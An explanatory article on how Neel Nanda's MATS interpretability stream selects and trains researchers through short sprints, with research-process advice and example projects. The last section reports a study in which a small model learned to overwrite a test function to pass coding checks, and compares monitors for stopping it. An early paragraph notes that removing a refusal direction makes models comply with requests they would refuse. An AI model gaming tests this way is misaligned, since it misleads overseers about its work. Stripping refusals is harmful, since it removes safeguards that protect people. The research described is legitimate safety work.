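# Research Sprints in Neel Nanda's MATS Stream: How Short Projects Train and Select Interpretability Researchers

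## The programme and the steps from application to research phase

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and trains newcomers to the field through MATS, a research fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced mentors. He starts with about four times as many participants as he can supervise, and they work online for five weeks. They spend the last two weeks on a research sprint, a project done in pairs with a fixed deadline. Admission to the main programme depends largely on how the sprint went.

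Mechanistic interpretability is the study of AI models' internals to understand why the models behave as they do. The internals are a model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular piece of text. Researchers with access to a model can read all of these numbers, but the numbers have no labels and no engineer chose them individually. In one project from Nanda's group, MATS fellows found a direction in the activations of openly available language models that controls whether a model refuses a request. When they removed that direction, using linear algebra that takes little compute, the models complied with requests they would normally refuse.

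Interpretability research has less ambitious goals now than when it began. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the historical goal of Anthropic's interpretability team as fully understanding how neural networks work by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year, that team has moved towards research that can help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda's team had already announced a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025), from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that stand in the way of safe advanced AI. This affects applicants because Nanda prefers projects that fit the new direction.

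Nanda studied pure mathematics at Cambridge, worked on language model interpretability at Anthropic under Chris Olah, and has also done independent research. He now mentors people mainly through his MATS stream (the group of fellows working under one mentor or mentoring team). According to the stream's profile page, MATS's *Neel Nanda*, he has worked with about 60 fellows. For summer 2026, MATS as a whole planned on 120 fellows and 100 mentors, its biggest cohort to that date.

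### The application task

Nanda set out every step in advance for the round that opened in August 2025, so the headcounts for that round are targets.

An applicant picks a problem in mechanistic interpretability, works on it for about 12 hours and sends Nanda a write-up. The limit is 20 hours, plus up to two more for an executive summary. General study beforehand does not count towards the limit, so someone new to the field can spend weeks on tutorials before starting work on the chosen problem.

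Nanda's ideal application teaches him something he did not know. The applicant states a hypothesis about a model, gathers evidence for and against it, and explains both clearly. For example, past fellows published a paper on whether a language model has an internal sign of recognising people or places it knows facts about. An applicant studying this question might record the model's activations while it reads famous names and then invented ones, and look for a pattern that separates the two. Such a pattern would support the hypothesis. The applicant could then look for evidence against it by testing a more mundane explanation, such as that the pattern merely follows how common the words in a name are. Nanda looks for truth-seeking and scepticism as well as clear writing, technical skill, pragmatism and good judgement about problems, so running that test ought to help an applicant even if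 the hypothesis fails.

Nanda supplies a long list of suggested problems, examples of successful past write-ups, and a folder of papers, tutorials and source code that a language model can read. Applicants may ignore the list. They may also submit work they did earlier, though he holds it to a higher standard. He favours rigorous practical uses of interpretability and studies of a model's high-level properties, which he calls model biology. He has become fairly pessimistic about reverse-engineering models completely. He tells people to try the obvious thing first. He thinks sparse autoencoders, which are tools for splitting activations into more interpretable parts, can be useful, but that people easily waste effort on them where something simpler would do as well or better.

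Nanda allows and strongly recommends using language models for coding, writing and anything else, because he wants to see how applicants would perform with the tools they would really use. Applicants are responsible for the quality of the result, and Nanda rejects documents that read like careless machine output. Outside his stream, MATS barred summer 2026 applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test or form allowed it, and warned that it might disqualify people who did.

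The next selection decision depends mostly on the write-up. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* reproduces a comment in which Nanda says that admission to his stream depends heavily on the work task and involves no interviews. The usual route into MATS assesses applicants in more stages. For winter 2027, MATS asked for a general application taking a few hours, with a 20-minute reasoning test and two references. Applicants in the empirical track could then face a coding assessment of three to five hours, and mentors often added interviews or work tests.

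The application task takes twelve to twenty hours, which is a lot to ask when Nanda rejects most applicants. He argues that it helps him find good applicants who do not look good on paper, and that it simulates research realistically enough to be worth doing whatever the outcome, though he says the assessment is still very noisy. Some unsuccessful applicants have told him that the task persuaded them to pursue a research career. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since people who regretted the hours had less reason to write to him.

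The people who reach the main programme come from varied backgrounds. Nanda lists 33 fellows over his four cohorts up to summer 2025. Nine were doctoral students or recent graduates in machine learning, seven were undergraduates and five were former software engineers. The rest included two quantitative traders and a neuroscientist.

### Five weeks online

For the August 2025 round, Nanda planned to announce decisions on 16 September and admit about 32 people to the exploration phase. This phase, the online part of the stream, ran from 29 September to 31 October.

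The first three weeks are part-time preparation, which participants structure themselves. They read papers, teach themselves techniques, attend talks and work together on throwaway mini-projects lasting a few days. They also need a partner for the sprint, and a mini-project is a natural way to try working with someone. Nanda offers sessions, resources and advice, but acknowledges that he is one person supporting more than thirty participants. Most events fall between 5pm and 8pm UK time, which is inconvenient for people in Asian time zones, though he does not consider the events essential. No admission decisions are made during these weeks, but Nanda warns applicants that some people find the competition very stressful, even though participants are generally cooperative. He also warns that the lack of structure works well for some and poorly for others, and that people with full-time jobs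 may struggle to find the time.

For the final two weeks, everyone works full-time in pairs, with each pair on a single research project. Nanda then chooses the roughly eight people (four pairs) with the best sprint projects. He scheduled those decisions for 6 November, six days after the sprint ended.

Most participants therefore stop here. They can apply again for the next cohort, and some find another mentor through the sprint. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow of Nanda's who now works at Anthropic and mentors a separate stream, offers in his MATS profile to interview sprint participants whom Nanda does not get to work with.

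Participants receive a stipend for the five weeks whether or not they advance, but the amount is uncertain for this cohort. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers the winter 2026 programme, lists $4,200 for people who also complete the main programme and $4,800 for people whom Nanda turns down. It does not explain the $600 difference. The lower figure matches the main programme's rate of $1,200 a week if the three part-time weeks count as half-time. The higher figure equals the stipend from two years earlier, so it may be left over from an older version of the text.

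### Twelve weeks in person, and the extension

The research phase for this cohort ran from 5 January to 27 March 2026 in Berkeley, California, with a stipend of $14,400. Each pair spends the phase writing a mechanistic interpretability paper, usually intending to submit it to a major machine learning conference.

Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week and gives some support over Slack. The meetings total 18 hours per pair over twelve weeks and, with four pairs, take six hours of his week. The fellows work full-time and do nearly all of the research outside these meetings. He sees his role as lending them his research taste, meaning his intuitions for choosing good problems and predicting which ideas will work. In a meeting he might advise a pair to abandon a dead end, propose another explanation for a result, or point to a paper they have missed. By his account, past fellows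 have said that he is good at attacking weak arguments and generating ideas, that he expects independence, and that he can be blunt.

MATS research managers meet most fellows every week to help them plan and deal with obstacles, and MATS pays for travel and housing. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan halfway through and present their work at a symposium at the end.

Fellows can apply for an optional extension, which Nanda describes as lasting 3 to 12 months, long enough to finish the paper and sometimes to publish a second. MATS makes the decision but asks for the mentor's endorsement and usually defers to it. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied to extend. The more selective stages of Nanda's stream end by early November, before anyone travels to Berkeley.

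### How the design developed

Nanda's online phase dates back at least to 2023, when it was called the "training phase". In its call for applications for winter 2023-24, MATS reported that 19 people had completed the phase in the previous round and that nine of them had continued. It planned two weeks of learning and two of sprinting for the next round, but the phase ended up longer. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) describes three weeks of preparation followed by a two-week sprint in pairs, between 20 November and 22 December 2023. The phase is still divided this way.

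Those three weeks included a lot of teaching. Nanda lectured on core techniques, brainstormed open problems and did research live while trainees watched. Reading groups worked through four well-known papers, and discussion groups considered questions such as whether mechanistic interpretability is useful at all. Trainees also tackled research challenges together, with a lot of pair programming (two people writing code jointly). The 2025 version still had talks and reading, but in describing it Nanda emphasised self-directed learning and mini-projects of several days. The programme moved towards more research practice and less instruction, though it is hard to tell how much the actual timetable changed because the description was written in advance.

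Nanda admitted 30 people to the 2023 training phase, and 10 of them, or one in three, progressed. The plan for 2025 was about 8 of 32, or one in four. That made the stream somewhat harder to get through, but the difference is only two or three people, since 32 entrants would have yielded 10 or 11 places at the 2023 rate. In the round before those two, nine of 19 people advanced, which is nearly half, although the 19 includes only those who finished the phase. Over the three rounds, the number of people who advanced stayed between eight and ten, while the online intake grew by about two thirds. This pattern fits well with Rocket and colleagues' view that mentor time is the limiting constraint on MATS as a whole. Nanda can add people to the largely self-run online phase with little extra work, but each extra pair in the research phase takes another hour and a half of his time every week.

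Funds were tighter in 2023, so 15 trainees took part unpaid, while 24 received $4,800 each. That makes 39 trainees, though Nanda admitted 30. The other nine were probably people who chose to audit the phase with no chance of progressing.

### The 2026 and 2027 rounds

The stream kept its own early admissions calendar in the cohorts that followed. For both winter 2024-25 and summer 2025, MATS noted when it opened general applications that Nanda's had already closed. The stipend was $12,000 each time. Ha (2025) explains in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* that the early start leaves room for the online phase. Applications for the summer 2026 round were due on 23 December 2025, with decisions around 12 January and again in mid-March, after the sprint. The target numbers were the same as before. MATS advertised a stipend of $15,000 for the main programme that summer, plus $12,000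 for computing.

| Cohort | Online phase | Entered | Advanced | Research phase | Main stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 20 Nov – 22 Dec 2023 | 30 | 10 | 8 Jan – 15 Mar 2024 | $4,800 a month |
| Winter 2026 | 29 Sept – 31 Oct 2025 | about 32 (planned) | about 8 (planned) | 5 Jan – 27 Mar 2026 | $14,400 |
| Summer 2026 | 2 Feb – 6 Mar 2026 | about 32 (planned) | about 8 (planned) | 1 June – 21 Aug 2026 | $15,000 |
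| Winter 2027 | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | 19 Jan – 10 Apr 2027 (all of MATS) | $19,200 |

It is unclear whether Nanda's stream is running in its usual form for winter 2027. MATS set a deadline of 6 September 2026 for that cohort and raised the stipend to $6,400 a month. Neither that announcement nor MATS's guide to winter 2027 admissions mentions an exploration phase or a separate round for Nanda. He may still have held a separate round, since his applications have often closed before the general ones opened. If he kept to the previous year's spacing, the online weeks would have begun in mid-October 2026 and admission decisions would have come in the second half of November.

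MATS still has a profile page for the stream. The page includes a passage about the winter 2027 cohort, but the same passage appears on other mentors' pages. Conmy's offer to interview people from Nanda's sprint is also still up, but it was already in the summer 2026 listings and may only remain because nobody has updated the text.

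## Why the training uses short projects

Beginners in Nanda's stream can finish several short projects in the time that one long project would take, so they get more practice at decisions that a long project requires only once. Nanda also gets to see how people do research before he commits months to supervising them.

The case for teaching through short projects rests on Nanda's account of research skill, published as a series of posts starting with *How I Think About My Research Process* in April 2025. He had supervised more than 20 papers by then. He presents it as a model that has worked for him and others but may not generalise, and he does not compare it with other ways of teaching research.

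### The four stages of research

Nanda divides research into ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation, though researchers often move back and forth between them.

Ideation means choosing a problem. Beginners tend to hold out for the best possible project before they have the judgement to recognise it. They may also become attached to the first one they try. Nanda tells them to pick something reasonable and start.

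In the exploration stage, a researcher has a topic, such as what changes inside a language model when its developers train it to chat, but no firm hypothesis. This stage is part of any project and is separate from the exploration phase of Nanda's stream. The researcher tries to gain information by running many quick experiments, plotting the results in different ways and reading what the model writes. Nanda says that working out what is going on often takes more than half of a project. Beginners often feel stuck here because they think they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step.

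The understanding stage begins when the researcher can write down a specific hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. One hypothesis Nanda gives as an example is that chat models store a summary of the user's message in the special token that marks its end. (Tokens are the chunks of text that a model processes.) A researcher could test this by replacing the activations at that token with activations recorded from a different message. If the model relies on that summary, its reply should shift towards the other message. If the reply stays the same, the model may be getting the information directly from the user's words. Nanda often designs experiments this way, imagining that a hypothesis is true and working out what else would follow. Beginners may feel convinced too soon and stop looking for other explanations.

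Distillation means reducing the findings to a few claims, gathering enough evidence to persuade a sceptical outsider, and writing up the results. Beginners often leave the writing until the last minute, even though writing tends to reveal gaps in the argument and missing experiments. Other beginners aim for a conference paper from the start, which can lead them to choose questions for their appeal to reviewers rather than their importance.

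### Ranking skills by feedback loop

These stages require many skills. Nanda ranks them by their feedback loops, the time between using a skill and finding out whether one used it well.

| Feedback loop | Skills | When to focus on them |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result | Mini-projects |
| Days | Understanding the field's main concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results | Mini-projects, with writing left until the sprints |
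| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to pivot; spotting bad ideas in advance | Sprints |
| Months | Coming up with good ideas | Sprints and full projects |

The categories are rough. For instance, people can learn to read a plot quickly but take much longer to learn to notice when a convincing plot does not support their claim.

Nanda recommends starting with the skills that give quick feedback because people get far more attempts at them. A beginner may fix several bugs in a day, but could wait months to find out whether a research idea was any good. *A model of research skill*, which draws on interviews with researchers, suggests that feedback is worse in research than in programming or start-ups, and that this makes research harder to learn. Nanda was one of the interviewees, so the paper is not fully independent support for his view.

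Nanda's teaching order follows from this ranking. He tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, which include linear algebra, the main interpretability techniques and coding a simple language model from scratch. He sets this limit because academic types often spend months reading papers before they write any code, and because people notice what they still need to learn once they start a project. Newcomers then spend two to four weeks on mini-projects, practising exploration and understanding. After that they work in research sprints of one or two weeks, and begin to choose their own problems and write up their results. After each sprint they switch to a new project unless the current one is going very well, in which case it can grow into a full project.

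Feedback speed only partly explains the order. Writing gives feedback within days by Nanda's ranking, but he leaves it until the sprints because he does not expect mini-projects to produce much worth publishing. One reader of his posts reported learning the stages in reverse, becoming passable at distillation first and ideation last. That is one person's experience, but some learners might benefit from writing earlier.

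Sprints give beginners more practice at the slower skills. In twelve weeks, a beginner doing two-week sprints can choose a problem and review the outcome six times, compared with once on a single twelve-week project.

More attempts also improve the odds of finding a good project. Suppose, for illustration, that one in five of a beginner's ideas deserves a longer project. Trying one idea then gives a 20% chance of finding a good one, and trying six independent ideas raises the chance of finding at least one to 74% (1 − 0.8⁶). A beginner whose fourth sprint goes well would have spent six weeks on three failures and have six weeks left for the project that worked.

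This calculation depends on two weeks being long enough to recognise a good idea. Some ideas need longer, and beginners who move on after two weeks will abandon a few of them. Nanda also warns that people who switch projects too readily never learn to get unstuck.

Participants in his stream complete only one full sprint before he decides whom to admit, so the argument for six applies better to people teaching themselves over several months.

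### Research taste

Nanda considers having good ideas the core of research taste, but in *My Research Process*, the third post in the series, he defines taste more broadly as the intuitions and judgement behind any research decision that has no obvious right answer. A researcher with good taste can tell an interesting anomaly from noise, for example, or predict that an experiment will give an inconclusive result. This takes gut feeling, but also technical knowledge and a sense of which problems matter to the field.

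Nanda compares a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network, which needs many varied examples before it performs well. Researchers get an example whenever they learn how one of their decisions turned out. For a big decision such as choosing a problem, that may happen only a few times a year.

Learners can get examples much faster from a mentor than from experiments. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, a learner can predict the answer and the reasoning behind it. If the prediction is wrong, the learner can ask why, then restate the mentor's argument to check their understanding. This takes minutes. Nanda likens it to supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labelled with the right answer. The comparison is imperfect because mentors' answers can be wrong. Nanda says that many mentors have poor research taste, and that a junior researcher who knows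 a problem in detail can sometimes make better decisions about it than a senior one.

Learners can do a similar exercise with published papers by reading the introduction, predicting the methods and results, and then checking their predictions. These papers are a biased sample because successful projects are more likely to be published, and Nanda warns that many papers are flawed.

Since research taste takes so long to develop, Nanda tells beginners to get their first problems from a mentor or by extending a published paper. This lets them skip the hardest decision, choosing a problem, and start practising skills that are quicker to learn. They could, for instance, repeat his group's work on refusal with a newer model, reusing the original paper's question, method and data. Applying the same method to a different behaviour would be harder.

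Short projects also help with overconfidence. Nanda finds that people generally become confident in their ideas well before their intuitions become accurate. He often mentors people who start out too attached to flawed ideas and respond badly to criticism, and says it helps them a lot to see some of those ideas fail. A sprint lets them see this within two weeks instead of the three months a failed paper might take.

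### Three mindsets that compete for time

In the second post of the series, also titled *My Research Process* (2025), Nanda describes three mindsets he thinks researchers need throughout a project: truth-seeking, prioritisation and moving fast.

Truth-seeking means actively looking for ways a result could be wrong. Nanda estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because he can see a simple, boring explanation that the authors never tested.

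Prioritisation means regularly asking whether the current task is the best use of time, and dropping it if it isn't. Moving fast means getting from an idea to a result quickly, for example by testing code on a small model before running it on a large one. It also means acting without knowing the right next step, which Nanda says he has struggled to do.

These mindsets conflict because time spent on one can't be spent on another. Each extra check on a result delays the next experiment, and so does each hour spent deciding what to do. Hurrying can introduce bugs that take more time to fix than the hurrying saved. Too much scepticism early on can also stop people from exploring a promising but unproven hypothesis, when they may need to explore it to work out how to test it.

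Nanda handles much of this by changing the balance from stage to stage. During exploration, he does not mind if researchers believe something false for a while, as long as they keep gathering varied evidence that could correct them. During understanding, he wants more numbers and randomly chosen examples, and he asks whether each observation was more likely under the favoured hypothesis or a rival. He also recommends separating planning from execution, so that people can carry out a plan without constantly worrying whether it is the best one.

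Competition for places may make the balance harder to strike in his stream. Pairs have two weeks to impress him, so they may be tempted to present an exciting result they have barely checked. Nanda says he prefers a well-analysed negative result to a poorly supported positive one, and that exciting results are more likely to be false. This should reduce the temptation if participants believe him.

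### Testing fit by watching people work

Credentials give limited evidence about these skills. Nanda says that research taste often transfers poorly between fields, so even an excellent record in physics may not predict good judgement in interpretability. In his career advice, he also says that productivity is very hard to assess in an interview, and that it is difficult to learn much about people before working with them.

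The ranking by feedback loop also suggests what a sprint adds to the application task. In that task, applicants can show that they write experiments quickly and interpret the results sensibly. A two-week sprint gives them time to commit to a direction, find out that it is failing and decide what to do next. It is still too short to show whether someone will keep having good ideas, but Nanda can use his own research taste to guide the people he admits. Because participants work in pairs, he can also see how they collaborate, though it is harder to tell who did what.

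Most other MATS streams rely more on applications, tests and interviews. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes one applicant's interviews with twelve mentors for the summer 2024 programme. Most of the interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and the applicant received five offers. The applicant concluded that machine learning research relevant to a mentor's interests counted for much more than other experience. That favours people who already have a research record, whereas five of the eight fellows in Nanda's summer 2025 cohort had minimal experience of mechanistic interpretability.

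MATS also tried to test taste more directly when selecting for its winter 2027 empirical track, using standardised assessments of research taste and technical skill. Paper applications have been weak predictors so far. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that they explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 23 people Nanda had trained entered the central screening for summer 2026 and 14 failed, although mentors still ranked eight of those 14 as people they might take.

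### Streams that hold the trial after admission

Some MATS streams also start with a trial period, but hold it after admission, so fellows can try out projects without risking their places.

For summer 2026, MATS described a "megastream" in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere would pitch projects to the fellows. Fellows would have about a week to try some of the projects before submitting their preferences, and would start their main projects in the second week. In a later listing, for autumn 2026, MATS kept the one-week trial but called the group the "Anthropic Stream".

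Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic gave their fellows much longer to choose a project. One fellow who worked with them from January to March 2026 wrote that the team spent about five of the twelve weeks running small experiments and looking for a project that excited them. The fellow enjoyed this and said the mentors encouraged people to pursue their own ideas, but it left only about seven weeks for the main project. The fellow wrote that most other teams took two weeks at most to choose.

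One Google DeepMind mentor in the autumn 2026 listing organises their whole programme into sprints, in which teams of two or three work on projects from a set list. The sprints are meant to keep the research moving quickly.

Admitting people first gives them security, because they know they will have a mentor and a stipend for the whole programme, and an unsuccessful trial takes up only part of it. The mentor takes more of the risk, having promised at least an hour a week to someone whose research they may know only from an application and a short interview. If the fellow is a poor fit, the mentor cannot easily give the place to someone else.

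Nanda's approach shifts much of this risk to participants. Under the planned numbers, 24 people complete the exploration phase without advancing. If the part-time weeks count as half-time, each does the equivalent of three and a half weeks of full-time work. Together they work 84 full-time weeks, as much as seven fellows would in a twelve-week research phase. At the stipend rates listed for winter 2026, MATS would pay them roughly $100,000 to $115,000 in total.

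Participants also have to wait to find out whether they have a place. Before an earlier round, one commenter had heard of people learning near the end of the phase that they would not continue, and worried that those who had kept their summer free would have no other options. The schedule Ha announced for summer 2026 gave people Nanda turned down more time to find something else, about two and a half months before the research phase began.

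Nanda also does extra work, including comparing about 16 sprint projects. In return, he gets much better evidence about the four pairs he chooses. Choosing the wrong pair would use up a quarter of his places and meeting time.

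## How a mini-project and a sprint are carried out

A mini-project and a sprint follow the same steps: choosing a question, exploring, testing a hypothesis, writing up and deciding whether to continue. They differ in how much people need to write and how long people should stay stuck before changing course. In September 2025, Nanda published time limits for both as advice to anyone learning the field.

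### Choosing a question

For a mini-project, Nanda suggests either extending a published paper or playing with something strange. An extension starts from a known result, so most of the work goes into testing. Open-ended play may start from an odd model, such as one that researchers have trained to conceal a secret word. A beginner can try several techniques for extracting the word. Nanda wants people to do some open-ended projects because the style is often unfamiliar to them. He steers beginners away from work that needs a lot of computing and from highly technical papers, such as the one introducing sparse feature circuits.

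By the time people reach sprints, they should be practising coming up with their own ideas. Nanda recommends spending at least an hour writing down 20 or more and ranking them by gut feeling. For each of the top few, he suggests asking what success would look like, what earlier work has already done, and how surprising it would be to spend a month on the idea and find nothing interesting.

### Exploring against the clock

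During exploration, people aim to learn as much as possible per hour. Nanda thinks they should make a new plot every few minutes if experiments run quickly. When they reach one of his limits, they should stop and try something else.

| | Mini-project | Sprint or longer project |
|---|---|---|
| Learning nothing | Change approach after 2 hours | Change approach after 5 hours |
| Still learning nothing | Consider another problem after two or three dead ends | Seriously consider a pivot after 2 days |
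| Regular check | Think of alternatives before any experiment over 30 minutes | Ask every hour or two whether the work is getting anywhere |
| Post-mortem | At least an hour | An hour or two |

Nanda does not explain why the limits differ, but they are similar shares of each project's time. With eight-hour days, two hours is 6% of a four-day mini-project, and five hours is 6% of a two-week sprint. Three two-hour dead ends take up 19% of the mini-project, and two days is 20% of the sprint.

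The limits apply only to time in which the researcher learns nothing. Time spent on an experiment that rules out an explanation does not count toward them, even without a positive result. Two hours spent rerunning the same broken code probably does.

The 30-minute rule makes people ask whether a slow experiment is the fastest way to get the information. Someone about to test every layer of a large model might realise that they could answer the question by testing three layers of a small one.

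Nanda usually advises researchers who are stuck to set a timer for five minutes and write down possible explanations, things they are curious about or directions to try. If this produces nothing, they can look for ideas by reading the model's output, changing the prompt or going through examples in the dataset, or spend half a day learning some background. Nanda considers getting unstuck a skill people can practise, and warns that the true explanation for something mysterious is usually one that nobody on the project has thought of yet.

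He also recommends keeping a research log of findings, with a separate document for the most interesting ones. In larger projects, people should write down why they chose an experiment and check later whether the reasoning held up. Without a record, they can easily remember a lucky guess as good judgement.

### Testing and writing up

When a researcher forms a hunch during exploration, Nanda suggests spending another five minutes brainstorming ways it could be false. The researcher then designs experiments to test the most serious possibilities.

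Nanda recommends removing or replacing each part of a complicated method to see whether it matters. One of his examples is RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it worked by adding a meaningful direction to the model's activations. Later researchers found that a random direction worked just as well, because the addition was so large that it broke the model. The inventors could have found this out by swapping in a random direction themselves.

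He also wants researchers to compare their method with a baseline, a simpler method that people might use instead. They should put as much effort into tuning the baseline as into their own method, or the comparison will make their method look better than it is. They should also note which predictions they made before seeing the results.

A write-up is optional for mini-projects. After a sprint that went well, Nanda encourages people to publish, even if only as a blog post. He suggests starting with one to three claims and the evidence for each, then writing a short summary, a bullet-point outline, and finally the full prose. The outline is often the best stage to ask for feedback because it is still easy to change. Writers who have spent weeks on a project overestimate how much readers will understand, so Nanda tells them to spell everything out. He also wants every write-up to include some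 randomly chosen examples, so that readers can see the researchers haven't picked only the best ones.

### Post-mortems and the decision to pivot

Every project ends with a post-mortem, in which the researcher asks what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made and what they would do differently. After a sprint, they also ask which skills improved, and they finish the post-mortem before deciding whether to continue.

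Under Nanda's rule, researchers pivot to a new project after a sprint unless they have a reason to continue the old one. Nanda expects beginners' projects to fail often, and worries that people will get bogged down in the first ambitious idea they are unwilling to give up. There is nearly always one more experiment that might rescue a project, so people who continue until they find a reason to stop can go on for months.

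The opposite error is to switch so readily that one never learns to get unstuck. The time limits also give some protection against this, because they separate changing approach from changing problem. A pair five hours into a dead end should try another approach to the same question, and should seriously consider abandoning the question only after two days. In a two-week sprint, that would still leave them eight working days.

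Nanda's team works on a similar schedule. In his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that team members choose a promising setting and follow their curiosity for about two weeks. They then look for an objective task that would show whether they have found something true and useful. If they cannot validate the finding, they try another approach or problem.

### An illustration: four days on truth probes

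This example and all its numbers are made up. A beginner takes on one of Nanda's suggested starter projects, replicating the truth probes from the paper *Geometry of Truth* on a newer model. A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and classifies the statement as true if the total passes a threshold. The beginner wants to know whether the probe works on kinds of statements it was not trained on. The baseline is to ask the model whether each statement is true.

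On day 1, the beginner records the model's activations on 1,000 statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". A probe trained on 800 of them classifies 97% of the other 200 correctly, and prompting the model directly gets 98%. The replication has worked, so the project continues. If the probe's accuracy had still been near chance (50%) after two hours, the beginner would have tried another layer or looked for a formatting mistake.

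**Day 2.** The same probe gets 94% on statements about chemical elements but only 12% on negated statements such as "Paris is not in Italy". Asking the model gets 97% on both. The 12% is a useful clue, because a probe that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time. A five-minute brainstorm suggests that the probe detects whether the city and country belong together and ignores the word "not". The beginner decides to test this hypothesis.

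**Day 3.** The beginner trains a second probe on a balanced mixture of plain and negated statements about cities, so that whether a city and country belong together no longer predicts whether the statement is true. If the activations held only that information, the new probe would score about 50%. It scores 91% on a similar mixture about elements, so the activations seem to hold something closer to truth, which the first probe missed. But the model gets 96% right when asked directly, so the probe has no practical use yet. The beginner decides to spend the last day on a case where asking should fail.

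**Day 4.** The beginner tells the model to give false answers. Asking the model now scores 5%, while the probe scores 88%. The beginner then realises a sceptic would object that anyone who knows the model is lying can reverse its answers and score 95%. The probe would be useful only if nobody knew the model was lying, and testing that requires a model that lies without being told to. There isn't enough time left for that, so the beginner stops and adds the idea to a list for future sprints.

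In the post-mortem, the beginner realises that reading 30 of the training statements on the first morning would have shown that none contained a negation. This would have made the first probe's failure on day 2 much easier to understand.

### A sprint on Gemma 9B

Caples, Nainani and colleagues (2025) began a much more technical project in the sprint for MATS 7.0, the winter 2024-25 cohort. They continued it after the sprint and published an interim report, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, in January 2025. The project builds on earlier work on sparse feature circuits, which Nanda later called too technical for a mini-project.

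A circuit is a small set of a model's parts that is enough to perform a particular task. Earlier researchers had looked for circuits among latents, the parts that sparse autoencoders separate out. Each latent is supposed to represent one concept. Their method needed three autoencoders for every layer, or 240 for a model with 80 layers. Caples and colleagues asked whether they could find circuits in a larger model, Google's Gemma 9B, with far fewer autoencoders.

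They used only four autoencoders, about ten layers apart, on the residual stream, the main channel that carries information from one layer to the next. Every later layer depends on this channel, so a few autoencoders should be enough to show which information the model needs, though they cannot show how or exactly where the model computed it.

The team also changed how they selected latents. The earlier method estimates each latent's importance separately and keeps those above a threshold. Caples and colleagues gave each latent an on/off switch and trained all the switches together to keep as few latents on as possible while the circuit still matched the full model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They replaced each switched-off latent with its average value.

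This worked better than the earlier selection method on every task tested. One circuit recovered 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 latents. The gap between the two methods was small on an easy grammar task and large on a harder one about Python dictionaries, where the earlier method never recovered more than half of the model's performance.

The dictionary task also produced the most interesting finding. A Python dictionary pairs keys with values, such as names with ages, and looking up a name that is not a key gives an error. The circuit suggested that Gemma predicts whether there will be an error by checking whether the name appeared earlier in the text. That rule would be flawed, since a name can also appear as a value, so the team wrote a dictionary with ages as keys and names as values, then looked up "Ethan". Gemma gave the correct response, an error, a probability of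 only 8% and gave 66% to the first digit of Ethan's age. This is good practice in testing a hypothesis, because the team used their explanation to predict a mistake and then found it. They illustrated it with a single prompt, so it is hard to say how reliably swapping the keys and values causes the mistake.

Readers found weaknesses that a two-week deadline makes likely. One pointed out that the team had not compared their widely spaced autoencoders with a fuller set or cited an earlier paper that used learned switches to find circuits. The same reader first called the work a remix of existing tools applied to narrow tasks, then withdrew this as too harsh. Another reader, who was reusing the code, found a bug in how the code calculated averages but did not know how much the bug affected the results. The team planned to test other numbers and placements of autoencoders and to try harder coding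 tasks.

By September 2025, Nanda was describing incremental work on sparse autoencoders as a fad that was nearly over. By incremental work he meant small improvements to the technique and papers, including some of his own, that mainly showed it could be applied to something. In his December talk, he said his team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had learned little in the first half of that year. They made more progress once they tested autoencoders on practical tasks. Autoencoders were good for suggesting unexpected explanations, but did worse than simpler methods, including probes, when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

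Nanda did not mention the Gemma project in this criticism, which only partly applies to it. He also said that finding a circuit was no longer enough unless it revealed something less obvious about the model, and the dictionary mistake partly meets that standard. Still, a pair can learn something new every few hours and meet every time limit while working in an area that their mentor will lose interest in within a year. The limits help people notice when a project has stalled, but are much less useful for noticing when a whole line of research is running out of useful results.

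### Two sprints from 2025

A project from the next winter's sprint fits Nanda's newer priorities better. Aria Wong and David Vella Zarb began studying reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward without doing the intended task. Wong extended the work, and the first report, *Steering RL Training*, came out in December 2025.

The experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by rewarding it for solving programming problems. A function called run_tests checked each solution, but a loophole let the model's code replace that function with its own. Before training, the model tried this 0.09% of the time. In every run, it learned to use the loophole within about 100 training steps, and by the end it cheated on 79% of problems. On another 14%, it replaced the function even though its answer was correct.

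The project then compared ways to prevent this, including penalising any answer that a monitor flagged as cheating and leaving flagged answers out of training. With a perfect monitor, the penalty reduced cheating to about zero and leaving answers out reduced it to 0.9%. Surprisingly, a probe that was only 80% accurate during training also eliminated cheating when combined with the penalty, whereas an artificially degraded monitor with 90% accuracy left an average of 15%. The probe may have been detecting early signs of cheating. But each average covers only three training runs, and the model learned to cheat in just one of the three with the 90% monitor, so one unlucky run could account for much of the difference.

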